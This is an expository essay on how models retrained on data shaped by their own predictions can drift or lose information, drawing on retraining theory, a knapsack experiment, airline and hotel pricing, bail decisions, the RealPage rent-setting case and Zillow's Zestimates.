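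The middle column is the most surprising, because 95% of each outcome reflects the model's own influence, yet retraining still converges on the truth. Hardt's explanation is that the signal pushes in the same direction every time, while the influence of the first model fades. This counts against the idea that a company's data become useless once the model dominates them. The number of retrainings also matters. A platform that retrains every night would complete 45 rounds in about six weeks, while a chain that retrains once a year would need 45 years.

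If α and β don't add up to 1, retraining converges to the wrong level. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.95, the fixed point is twice the signal, so a video of quality 100 gets a prediction of 200 and a video of quality 60 gets 120. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the order of the alternatives but not their absolute values. The order is enough for a platform that only has to decide which video to show first, but a florist has to know whether to order 43 bouquets or 86.

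Even the ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong everywhere. When Hardt lets β differ from case to case, each case has its own fixed point, and the order can change. Suppose two shops have signals, already multiplied by α, of 10 and 12. If the first follows the model closely, with a β of 0.5, and the second follows it loosely, with a β of 0.2, their forecasts settle at 20 and 15. The busier shop now has the lower forecast, only because its manager follows the model less closely.

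Hardt also shows that an analyst may not have to wait for the loop to settle. In the first column of the table, the model falls by 25 and then by 12.5, and the ratio of these changes, 0.5, is β. The signal's contribution is 125 − 0.5 × 150 = 50, and dividing that by 1 − β gives 100 after two retrainings. The method is exact when the data have no noise. It also gives 100 in the second column, but if sampling error made the third model 145.225 instead of 145.125, the estimate would be about 122. The weaker the signal, the more precisely a company has to measure the changes. The method fails if α or β changes from one round to the next.

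### What regularization can and cannot do

If β is above 1, the model's influence feeds on itself. With α at 0.2 and β at 1.2, a first model of 150 becomes 200, then 260, then 332. Hardt controls this with regularization, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to keep a model from memorizing accidents in its training data. He uses it to weaken the feedback. With a penalty of size δ, the rule becomes

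new model = (α × signal + β × old model) / (1 + δ),

which converges whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For positive feedback, a company that knows roughly how strong β is can always choose a penalty that is large enough.

In the example, a δ of 0.5 changes the sequence from 150, 200, 260 to 150, 133, 120, and the model settles at about 67. The penalty stops the runaway loop but leaves the model a third below the truth. If β is known, Hardt's formulas can convert the result back to the stable point of the original problem, but this doesn't help here because that point is negative whenever β is above 1 and both coefficients are positive. In the example it is 0.2 × 100 / (1 − 1.2) = −100. The ranking of several items would still be right if they all had the same α and β. For rankings, Hardt also proposes a second method, which rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after every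 round and converges however strong the positive feedback is.

Anagnostides and colleagues are less enthusiastic about penalties. They warn that adding regularization until retraining converges can remove the meaningful equilibria, so the company solves a different problem. The two papers are compatible because Hardt assumes feedback so regular that he can write the stable point in one line, while the hard cases involve many quantities that affect each other. A chain in which one shop's price changes another shop's sales probably falls somewhere in between.

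No penalty can restore a missing signal. With α at 0 and β at 1, a δ of 0.1 takes the first model from 150 to 136, 124, 113 and 102 in four rounds. Someone who stopped looking there would think the penalty had worked, but later rounds continue toward zero.

### When deployment weakens the signal

Hardt's basic theorem takes α as given. His extensions allow α and β to change over time, but none of them includes a drop in α caused by using the model. According to the argument about local judgment, using the model does reduce α, so the rest of this discussion is an inference from his equations that goes beyond what he proved.

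Whether α is likely to shrink depends on where the signal comes from. On the video platform it comes from viewers, who can stop watching a dull video however prominently the platform displays it. Running the model for another year gives them no reason to find dull videos less boring. In a company that trains a model on its employees' decisions, the signal comes from the employees. If a manager's order is 30% her own estimate and 70% the recommendation, then α is 0.3. If she comes to trust the recommendations more, or her boss tells her to stop departing from them, α falls and β rises by the same amount.

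The speed at which α shrinks makes a large difference. If α is 0.5 in the first round and then halves every time, the model starts at 150 and ends up stuck at about 114. If α goes from one half to one third to one quarter and so on, it still approaches zero, but the model reaches the truth, with 4.5 points of error left after ten rounds and half a point after 99. The dividing line comes from a result Hardt proved about language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text. The share of fresh data can shrink forever and the model will still reach the truth, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Managers who depart from the system a little less often each year may therefore provide enough information to correct it, but if they stop within a few rounds, the model keeps whatever error it had at that point.

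With α at zero and β at 1, a model that was right when the managers stopped deciding stays right until the true value changes. Falling accuracy (step 6) therefore requires a changing world (step 4) as well as step 3. If the true value rises by one unit every round, the model's lag settles at 1/α, so a model with α at 0.5 ends up two units behind and one with α at 0.05 ends up 20 units behind. With α at zero, the model falls another unit behind every round. A small α above zero may be the most common case in practice, and it would be easy to miss because the forecasts still follow the trend. But they follow it late, and the orders based on them pull the records toward the old level.

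Accuracy can also fall in an unchanging world if β is above 1, or if people do worse with the model's help than the model does alone. The equations don't determine whether people do worse.

### The knapsack experiment

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies what happens when a company trains a model on human decisions, gives the model to the same people, and trains the next version on the decisions they make with its help. The motivating example is a healthcare company that learns from doctors' diagnoses because checking every patient's true diagnosis would cost too much. In the theory, the correct answers stay the same, but the quality of the decisions changes, and so does the quality of the next model.

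The collaborative characteristic function gives, for each level of model quality, the quality of the decisions people make with that model's help. If people improve on the model, the next model learns from their better decisions and is better itself, and this repeats until people no longer add anything. If people do worse with the model's help than the model does by itself, each version is worse than the last until the decline stops. Both paths end at a stable point where the model and the people it assists perform equally well.

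The same function can lead to improvement or decline, depending on the first model's accuracy. Suppose that doctors reach 88% accuracy when they see advice from a model that is right 85% of the time, but a model that is right 70% of the time misleads them so often that they reach only 65%. Accuracy will rise at the company that launches the better model and fall at the other, even if their doctors are equally good. Neither company can tell which path it is on, because each scores its model by how well it matches the doctors' diagnoses. If the model learns those diagnoses perfectly, the score is perfect at every stable point.

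To estimate part of this function, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem because it has a known right answer. A person picks from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. They recruited 1,408 people in the UK and analyzed the results of 1,289, after removing those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. The score was the value packed as a percentage of the maximum possible. Filling the knapsack at random scores about 60%.

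Some participants worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. People who worked alone under the same payment rules scored 90.9%. People with the worst model scored 89.4%, far above the model's 72% and slightly below the people without help, although the second difference could be due to chance. People with the best model scored 92.6%, about half a point above the model, which could also be due to chance. Bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% made no detectable difference to people working alone.

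If a company started with the 72% model, its second model would learn from decisions worth 89.4% of the maximum, and people would improve on that model too. Sühr and colleagues drew straight lines between the six measured points and estimated that any starting model between 72% and 92% would lead to a stable point near 92%. In this setting, the loop recovers from a poor first model and ends slightly above what people achieve by themselves.

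The stable point would have been higher if people had always submitted the better of the recommended solution and their own. The screen showed the values of both, but people still sometimes submitted the worse one. This happened more often with the better models, because a person who departs from a very good recommendation usually does worse. The result also depends on the measure. When Sühr and colleagues counted only perfect solutions, which people found about 20% of the time without help, the loop had no stable point in the range they tested, so the share of perfect solutions could have kept rising.

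The experiment did not train each new model on the decisions people made with the previous model's help. That would have required a new round of participants for each generation, so Sühr and colleagues trained all six models at once on optimal solutions. They checked afterward that models trained on the participants' answers would have covered a similar range of quality, but two models with the same average score can make different mistakes, and people may be better at spotting some mistakes than others. The estimate of 92% also assumes that each new model copies the assisted decisions perfectly. If people add three points to a 90% model and the next version loses four points in copying their decisions, it scores 89%, so scores fall from one version to the next even though people improve on every model they see.

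A puzzle also leaves out most of what makes local judgment valuable. All the weights and values are on the screen, so participants can contribute attention and arithmetic but no private information, such as news of a graduation. The right answer doesn't change between model generations, and the model's recommendations can't affect it the way a treatment recommendation affects a patient. Ten problems in one sitting are too few for anybody to lose a skill or stop paying attention. Sühr and colleagues measured the function in people who had just met the system, and it may have a different shape after two years of use. Their result is therefore good evidence that feeding assisted decisions back into a model doesn't have to make it worse, but we can learn little from it about whether private information survives.

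### Changing people and learning about them

The bank, the flower chain and the video platform each have data on everyone their model affects, but companies often have data on only some of those people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask in *Performative Learning Theory* how well a model trained on a sample will work for a wider population when its predictions change the sample, the population or both. One of their examples is a navigation company that tests a new routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

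They derive upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. The limits grow with the share of people in the sample who react to the predictions. In ordinary statistics, a large enough sample makes the limit as small as one likes. Here that works only if the reacting share shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If 10% of drivers always change their route, their reactions add the same amount to the limit whether the sample has a thousand drivers or a million. Repeated retraining also raises the limit, and if people react strongly enough, the limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

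In the worst case, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and do what it predicts, so its forecasts look excellent, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The company would be most confident in its model just before the release in which it failed.

Rodemann and colleagues calculated their limits for German job seekers. Job centers want to offer training to people who are predicted to stay unemployed for a long time. If the training works, those people find jobs and the prediction turns out wrong. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one change in their recorded details within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the limit on the extra error was about 0.3 on the logarithmic scale commonly used to score probability forecasts. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores about 0.69 on that scale, so a limit of 0.3 allows a large error. The 3%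 whose details changed accounted for 0.29 of the limit, and ordinary sampling uncertainty accounted for 0.01.

They then simulated job centers that send between 1% and 50% of people to training, assuming that training always works. The limit rose with the share sent to training. This is a trade-off for a job center because the predictions are meant to help people find work, and if the center trained nobody, it would have excellent data but its predictions would help no one. Similar conflicts arise in hospitals, where a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the illness that the model predicted.

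These are upper limits on the possible error, and they don't measure how much accuracy any job center lost. Actual errors could be far smaller than 0.3. The German records don't include the predictions people saw, so the 1,816 changes may have had other causes. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

They advise keeping the first model, which learned from people who had not yet reacted to any predictions, and using the later data to estimate how people respond. This is sensible for a navigation company that tests a new model for a few weeks. It is riskier over several years, because their limits cover only the changes people make in response to predictions. For example, a flower chain that kept its first model would be using forecasts that don't account for the new school.

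## What is lost when every decision follows one recommendation

A manager's decision can be useful to head office even if she knows nothing special about her neighborhood. If she charges a different price from a similar shop across town, the difference in their sales shows how customers respond to price. Models depend on this variation between decisions in similar cases to learn what each decision causes, and it disappears when every manager follows one recommendation. Step 3 of the argument, that new records hold less independent information, could therefore be true even of a chain whose managers have no local knowledge.

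### Why a model needs more than one price

Suppose 50 of the flower shops charge $10 for a bouquet and sell 40 a week, while 50 similar shops charge $12 and sell 32. Each bouquet costs the shop $4, so a shop in the first group earns $240 a week and a shop in the second earns $256. Head office concludes that $12 is the better price and tells every manager to charge it. Each of the 100 shops then sells 32 bouquets a week, as the model forecast.

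A year later, more people work near the shops, and some would buy flowers on the way home at $10 but not at $12. Each shop could now sell 48 bouquets at $10 and earn $288. At $12 it still sells 32, so nothing in the database changes, and the chain misses out on $3,200 a week while its forecasts remain perfect. Under the old arrangement, the 50 cheaper shops would have sold out in the first week.

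The loss is gradual when managers keep a little freedom. A standard way to estimate the effect of price is to fit a straight line through prices and sales. The typical error in the slope of that line, its standard error, is roughly

standard error = σ / (s × √n),

where σ is the spread in sales that price doesn't explain, s is the standard deviation of the prices, and n is the number of records. Suppose σ is 10 bouquets. With 50 shops at $10 and 50 at $12, s is $1 and the standard error is one bouquet per dollar, which is small next to the true effect of four. If head office sets the price at $11 and lets managers depart from it by ten cents either way, s falls to $0.10 and the standard error rises to ten. The chain would need 100 times as many records to get the old precision back. If s is zero, no number of records is enough.

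Decisions also have to vary across similar cases for a model to estimate their effects. Managers tend to charge more when they expect a busy week, so high prices and high sales go together, and a model that compares busy weeks with quiet ones may wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales.

### Incomplete learning

In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2012), J. Michael Harrison, N. Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi studied a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves but doesn't know which. The seller offers each customer a price, sees whether the customer buys, updates its belief, and then charges the next customer whatever price looks most profitable. They showed that such a seller can go on selling forever without finding out which curve is right. This is called incomplete learning, and it happens when the seller's belief stops moving before it reaches the truth because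 the prices it charges no longer give it any information.

The trap is the price at which the two curves cross. For the flower chain that price is $12, because a shop sells 32 bouquets at $12 whether or not the new commuters exist. Suppose head office thinks there is a 20% chance that they exist. It then expects each shop to sell about 42 bouquets at $10 and earn $250, less than the $256 it earns at $12. So it charges $12, sells 32 bouquets a shop, and a year later still thinks the chance is 20%. It would have tried $10 only if it had initially put the chance above one in three.

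Head office loses money here because it picks each price only for that week's profit and any learning is a by-product, not because it makes a statistical mistake. Harrison and colleagues proved that, under one further assumption, a seller can fix this with a mild kind of deliberate price experiment, in which it keeps its price a minimum distance away from the uninformative one. Its total loss compared with a seller who knew the right demand curve then stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

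### How an airline's own data can mislead it

Harrison's seller at least includes the truth among the possibilities it considers. When the truth is left out, new data can make decisions worse.

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at several fares and hold some back for passengers who book late and pay more. The number held back is the protection level. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, an airline keeps protecting seats as long as the chance of selling the next one at the high fare exceeds the low fare divided by the high fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004 conference paper, expanded for a journal in 2006) examines what happens when an airline uses this rule with a wrong model of its customers and keeps updating that model from sales.

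In their example, a flight has 100 seats and the fares are 1 and 0.7, say $100 and $70. The airline's revenue manager believes that about 75 bargain hunters will try to book first, followed by about 75 people who will pay full fare. He protects 70 seats for the full-fare customers because there is about a 70% chance that at least 70 of them will turn up. In fact, the customers come in three groups of about 50. The first will buy only the cheap ticket. The second will take a cheap ticket if there is one and otherwise pay full fare. The third, which books last, buys only at full fare. Since about 100 people are willing to pay $100, it would be best to protect 95 seats.

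The simulated airline then updated its protection level after every flight, using the number of full-fare tickets it had sold. In each of ten simulated histories, the level started at all 100 seats and fell until it reached zero, the worst possible value. Average revenue at each level is roughly as follows.

| Seats protected | How the airline gets there | Average revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|
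| 95 | It knows its customers | $9,700 |
| 70 | It uses the wrong model and never updates it | $9,100 |
| 0 | It uses the wrong model and updates it on its own sales | $7,100 |

The wrong model costs the airline $600 a flight, and updating it costs another $2,000. Updating loses money because the airline treats the number of full-fare tickets it sold as the number of people who wanted one. Once the cheap seats are gone, it can sell only the protected seats. If it protects 70, it records 70 sales when 100 people want them and 65 when 65 people do. As with the flower orders, the airline can use sales to correct a level that is too high but almost never one that is too low, so each update lowers the level a little.

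Better records would have solved the problem in this example. If the airline had counted everyone who asked for a full-fare ticket, including the people it turned away, it would have counted about 100, and it would have protected 95 seats even with the same rule and the same wrong model.

Counting requests doesn't always work, though. Suppose 90 travelers want to take a 100-seat flight, and all of them would pay $100 but prefer to pay $70. If the airline protects every seat for the $100 fare, it sells 90 tickets at that price. It concludes that 90 people want full-fare tickets, so next time it protects 90 seats and sells the other ten at $70, which leaves 80 travelers paying full fare. It then protects 80 seats, and 70 people pay full fare. By the tenth flight everyone pays $70, and revenue has fallen from $9,000 to $6,300. The airline turned nobody away and its records are complete, but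 they include no recent flight on which it closed the cheap fare and saw what people did.

Kleywegt and colleagues blame an incorrect model combined with data that its own decisions have shaped, and the two examples support them. The damage is much smaller when either part is missing. Their results come from proofs and simulations, but they also say some people in the industry already knew about the spiral. A person who closed the cheap fare early on a few flights, even for a bad reason, would have given the airline the evidence it needed.

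### Hotel managers who followed advice late

People don't always act on recommendations immediately, and their delays can create accidental variation. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, uses this variation in 14 months of data from a company that recommends room prices to independent hotels in Europe. The data cover about 60,000 bookings at nine hotels, mostly family-run and in resorts. For every room type and date of stay, they include the recommended price, the price the manager set, and any bookings.

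Hotels have the same problem as the flower shops, because managers raise prices when they expect to be busy. When Garcia and colleagues estimated the effect of price on bookings without using the recommendations, they often found that higher prices went with more bookings, even after allowing for the season. Economists usually get around this by looking for price changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a jump in costs. If the wholesale price of roses doubles, every florist charges more, and the drop in sales shows how customers respond. But hotels' costs rarely change from week to week.

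Instead, Garcia and colleagues used the managers' delays. Suppose the system detects on Monday that demand for a weekend in March has risen and raises its recommended price from €100 to €108. The manager is busy and doesn't update the price until Wednesday. Demand is high on all three days, but customers pay €100 on Monday and Tuesday and €108 on Wednesday, so the difference in bookings is due to the price.

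This works only if the delays have nothing to do with demand, and there is good evidence that most of them came from the managers' workloads. The manager of the one city hotel changed prices mainly on Tuesdays and Saturdays and seldom on Thursdays and Sundays, while the recommendations changed at a steady rate all week. The manager of a typical hotel had to enter 300 numbers to update every price for the next two months. Just over half of all price changes happened when a manager accepted a whole week of recommendations for one type of room.

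At the median hotel, raising the price by €3 cut bookings by about 1%. Garcia and colleagues checked this using only the times when a manager accepted a whole week of recommendations, comparing bookings on the day before and the day after with those at other hotels. The estimate was similar for all the hotels together but too noisy to use for any single hotel.

The delays also cost hotels little. If all of an average hotel's 2,000 or so current prices were wrong by €7, it would lose an estimated €40 a day. That is too little for a family running a hotel to spend time on, and the delays let the company that advises the family learn how the hotel's customers respond to prices.

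The method makes the strong assumption that the recommendation already reflects everything the manager knows about demand. Garcia and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the company trains its clients to pass on local news. If a manager raises the price for a wedding she hasn't reported, high prices will again coincide with high bookings, and the method will underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. Garcia and colleagues say that their approach would fail for a loan officer who departs from a recommendation because of something she learned about the client.

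One of their results suggests that managers did have some private information. When they repeated the check with every case in which a manager changed a whole week of prices, whether or not the new prices matched the recommendations, the estimated effect of price turned positive. They attribute this to what managers knew about demand.

### What full automation would gain and lose

In their next paper, *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner reached a different view of the managers. They used data from the same nine hotels to study whether the hotels should let the system set prices by itself. Recommendations for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. Across the full data, 67% of price changes copied the new recommendation exactly. The share was 84% in the part of the data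 the researchers focused on, where the price had initially matched the recommendation.

The company's reputation depends on its clients' revenue, and it doesn't have to do the work of changing prices, so it would like managers to update them more often than they do. Garcia and colleagues argue that this gives it a reason to exaggerate, because a manager will ignore a small recommended change but may act on a big one. They couldn't examine the company's algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behavior. When managers set a price by hand, they moved it by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if they didn't fully trust it. Using a model of both the company and the managers, Garcia and colleagues estimated that recommendations moved about 1.2 times as far as the algorithm's own information justified. If the algorithm's best guess rose by €10, it would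 recommend a rise of €12, and a manager who copied it would overshoot by €2. If the company later trained on these prices, it would be learning partly from its own exaggeration.

Managers who received price recommendations avoided only 1% to 3% of the losses of a hotel that never changes its prices. An automatic system would avoid an estimated 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel.

Those percentages also measure how much of the relevant information the algorithm has. In the model, the best price changes with information the algorithm has and information that only the manager can find, with some effort. An automatic price responds only to the first kind, so the share of losses it avoids equals the algorithm's share of the information. If automation avoids 4% of the losses at one hotel, the manager there could in principle supply the other 96% of the information. Even at the hotel that gains most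 from automation, she could supply 64%. Garcia and colleagues write that managers' information is at least five times as valuable as the algorithm's, although their pooled estimates for all the hotels imply a ratio of about two.

This conflicts somewhat with the first paper's assumption that the system already has what the managers know. The two can be partly reconciled, because in the second paper managers seldom use what they know. Looking into a price takes time, so they usually leave it unchanged or copy the recommendation. If their private knowledge rarely affects prices, it can't bias the first paper's estimates by much. But it also rarely gets into the data, so most of the local knowledge that automation would shut out was already missing from these hotels' records.

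About 80% of the estimated gain from automation comes from changing prices promptly, but this would end the delays that showed how customers respond to price. Once every price always equals the recommendation, nobody can compare Tuesday's bookings at the old price with Wednesday's at the new one. The estimated gains leave out this loss of information because they take the quality of the algorithm's information as given. A hotel could gain the 4% to 36% in the first year, then lose part of it if its customers changed and the system was slow to detect the change.

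How serious this is depends on how the automatic system works. In 2019, the economist Castillo, whose work Garcia and colleagues cite, used sudden jumps in a ride-hailing company's pricing algorithm to estimate what passengers would pay for rides. A hotel system could produce similar jumps by accident. If it rounds prices to the nearest €5, a night that it values at €97.40 will cost €95 and a nearly identical one that it values at €97.60 will cost €100. A system that sets exact prices with no random variation will price each night better but produce less information about how guests respond to price.

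### Outcomes that nobody sees

A company sees how many people bought at the price it charged, but in other decisions, one of the options leaves the outcome unknown. A judge who releases a defendant before trial finds out whether the defendant comes back to court or is arrested again. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what would have happened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes a model learns from, or labels, exist only for cases in which somebody chose a particular option.

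When every judge follows one recommendation, it is hard to tell whether a model would do better than the judges. If the model would release someone whom a judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem with New York City data by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases more or less at random.

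Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, 14 of whom get into trouble, and a strict judge releases 80, 11 of whom do. Jailing the ten defendants the model ranks riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 would also leave 80 released. If five of those ten are among the 14 who got into trouble, nine bad outcomes remain, compared with the strict judge's 11. Both figures come from observed outcomes, because the judges released all of these defendants.

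Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These large gains are evidence that replacing local judgments doesn't always make decisions worse. But the researchers could measure the gains only because the judges disagreed. Even a lenient judge's mistakes were useful, because releasing people who were bad risks let the researchers check the model's ranking.

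Suppose every judge follows the model and jails the riskiest 20% of defendants. A few years later, the court starts texting people reminders of their hearings, and many defendants who used to miss court now appear. New data would show this change among the defendants whom judges still release, but there would be no new outcomes for the 20% in jail, so the model would keep recommending jail based on old cases. Employers have the same problem with people they don't hire.

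### Rent-setting software

The researchers in Garcia's studies chose hotels partly because their neighbors did not take advice from the same company, which avoided the possibility that the software was coordinating competitors' prices. American apartment buildings offer a test of the opposite case, because competing landlords in the same city use software from RealPage. The Texas company is the largest provider of commercial rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings in the United States.

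In August 2024, the federal government sued RealPage under antitrust law. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, the government alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data on applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The software also allegedly had rules, called "guardrails," that overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. The government argued that landlords who agreed to use the software as RealPage had designed it were in effect agreeing to align their prices.

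It is harder to establish how closely landlords followed the software. In September 2026, the government proposed a settlement with Pinnacle, a large apartment manager. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the settlement, Pinnacle reviewed the recommendations daily and used the software to set rents for floor plans and even for single apartments. The RealPage settlement covers features that accept recommended prices automatically. But the government's summaries of its allegations in the two cases do not include an acceptance rate. The government's argument depends on shared data and the software's design, so it could hold even if landlords often rejected the recommendations.

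An acceptance rate would also be a poor measure of the remaining variation. When the hotel managers changed a price, they usually copied the recommendation exactly, but they changed prices so seldom that the recommendation often changed in between, and those delays were informative. A landlord who always charged $20 more than the recommendation would have an acceptance rate of zero, yet her rents would move exactly with the model's. A better measure is how much rents vary after accounting for changes in the recommendations.

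When neighbors' rents move together, a model can also misjudge how many tenants a rent increase drives away. Suppose two buildings on the same street have 100 tenants each. If only one raises its rent by 5%, it loses ten tenants to the other. If both raise their rents by 5% in the same month, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go nearby, and each building loses two. A model trained on months when both raise rents would learn that a 5% increase drives away two tenants. That is true as long as everyone follows the model, but a landlord acting alone would lose five times as many. This error would push rents up, whereas the airline's error pushed its prices down. The government's case is about the harm to renters and to competition, so the documents include no test of whether RealPage's models made this error.

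If a building had less than two years of its own history, or too few apartments of one type, RealPage could borrow another building's records, which it called surrogate data. It could also use a "synthetic curve," a demand or supply curve drawn up without any transactions. Two competing buildings that relied on the same borrowed data or the same curve would respond to the market in the same way, even if neither landlord saw the other's figures. The settlement therefore bars RealPage from using the same surrogate data or curves for competing buildings with different owners.

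Several other terms relate to the loop between recommendations and records. RealPage must let landlords reject or override a recommended price, and each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. The software generally can't use private data from competing buildings to recommend a price. Private data used for training must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases, and the existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state.

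These rules protect landlords' freedom to decide differently, which is the source of variation. When the Justice Department announced the settlement, Abigail Slater, then head of its antitrust division, said, "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions." But the rules also make the training data older and coarser. A model trained only on leases at least a year old will be late to reflect changes in what renters want, and one that treats a whole state alike can't capture differences between cities in how quickly renters move out. A building's own recent data can partly make up for this.

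The federal case against RealPage ended when a judge in North Carolina approved a settlement, as Dixon (2026) reported in May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. A group of states has told the same court that the deal does not resolve their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is suing RealPage and several landlords separately, and a judge has canceled the trial date of March 29, 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Renters also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation, as Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Because RealPage settled with the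 government, the government's account of how the software aligned rents remains an allegation.

The proposed terms for Pinnacle go further than RealPage's. Pinnacle could not use another company's rent-setting software if the algorithm had been trained on any other landlord's data, or if the software pooled information from Pinnacle buildings with different owners. If every landlord had to follow such rules, competing buildings would no longer get their prices from the same model. Each model would have far fewer buildings to learn from, so a landlord would depend more on differences among its own managers' prices to find out what its tenants will pay.

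## When many judgments start to copy one estimate

Independent decisions show a company what each price causes. They are also useful because people who judge separately make mistakes that partly cancel out. If every florist in a chain guesses how many customers a new school will bring, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is usually close. If they all start from head office's guess, they all repeat its mistake, and averaging can't remove it. Testing step 3 of the argument, that new records hold less independent information, therefore requires measuring how correlated the errors in those records are, as well as counting the records.

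### How many judgments a crowd is worth

Suppose 100 estate agents value the same house, and each is typically off by $10,000. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one agent's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if all the errors are identical. Averaging n such judgments is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

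The typical error of the average is $10,000 divided by the square root of the effective number.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of agents | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | $3,300 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | $7,100 |

Hiring more agents barely helps once their errors are correlated, because the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.1, a million agents are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

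Now suppose the agents' errors start out independent, but each agent looks up the same online estimate before answering and moves part of the way toward it. The estimate is also typically off by $10,000, for reasons unrelated to the agents' own mistakes.

| Weight on the online estimate | One agent's typical error | ρ | Effective number | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | 0 | 100 | $1,000 |
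| 25% | $7,900 | 0.1 | 9.2 | $2,600 |
| 50% | $7,100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | $5,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | 1 | 1 | $10,000 |

An agent who gives the estimate half the weight becomes more accurate, but when all agents do this, their average becomes five times worse. No agent would discover this from her own results, which would correctly show that the estimate helps her.

The damage depends on how accurate the estimate is. If it were typically off by only $2,000, giving it half the weight would cut each agent's error to $5,100 and leave the average off by $1,100, about the same as before. Copying a shared estimate is therefore harmless only if it is about as accurate as the whole crowd, not just more accurate than one person.

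### What a list price adds to a Zestimate

House prices are a good test because millions of people see the same estimate, and that estimate is based partly on what they do. Zillow, the leading American property site, publishes an automatic valuation called the Zestimate for about 116 million homes. It uses a neural network to calculate Zestimates from tax records, past sales and the databases where agents list homes, and updates them several times a week. Zillow describes Zestimates as "designed to track the market, not drive it."

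Once a home is for sale, the model also takes in its list price, which is the price the seller asks for. That price contains a local judgment, since the seller knows whether the kitchen is new and an agent has usually walked through the rooms. Zillow reports the median error for homes with and without this information. Half of all Zestimates land closer to the sale price than the median error, and half land further away. The August 2026 figures below come from an Illinois estate agent, Firks (2026), who quotes them in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*

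| Zillow's median error | Homes for sale | Homes not for sale |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| July 2025 | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |

On a $400,000 home, the latest median errors are about $7,100 with a listing and $28,800 without one. This gap supports step 1 of the argument, that the records hold information the model can't get elsewhere. The benefit also varies by place. In July 2025, local information from listings cut the median error by nine percentage points in Pittsburgh, from 11.4% to 2.4%, and by about three in Las Vegas, from 4.3% to 1.2%.

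But the comparison overstates what the seller's judgment is worth. A listing brings other new facts, such as an up-to-date description of the home. The list price also helps set the sale price, because buyers negotiate from it. A model that repeated the list price would therefore look accurate even if the seller had picked the number badly. Firks warns sellers that a Zestimate moving toward their list price is "closer to an echo" than to confirmation.

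Zillow's long-run record shows no sign of a collapse in accuracy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Zillow's home price estimates accurate?* gives Zillow's median error as 13.6% in 2006 and 8% in 2015, without separating homes for sale from the rest. The error for homes not for sale has risen gradually since 2022, but Zillow has also added about 12 million homes, which may be harder to value. A falling error doesn't prove that the model improved either, because the Zestimate influences the sale prices that Zillow scores it against.

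### How much sellers and buyers follow it

To measure that influence, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, recorded the Zestimates that Zillow displayed for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Comparing Zestimates with prices isn't enough, because a better house would have a higher Zestimate and a higher price even if the Zestimate had no influence.

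Fu and colleagues therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. If a change raises the estimated value of a third bathroom, the Zestimates of homes with three bathrooms jump within days, although nothing about the homes has changed. If their owners then ask for more than before, relative to other sellers, the Zestimate probably caused the increase. The method assumes that people's own views of bathrooms didn't change at the same time.

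A Zestimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the list price by 0.73%. If Zillow overvalues a $400,000 home by $10,000, the seller asks for about $7,300 more. When Fu and colleagues looked only at homes listed within about a month of an update, the effect was 0.58%. Zillow's model therefore learns from list prices that partly reflect its own earlier estimates, as predicted in step 3.

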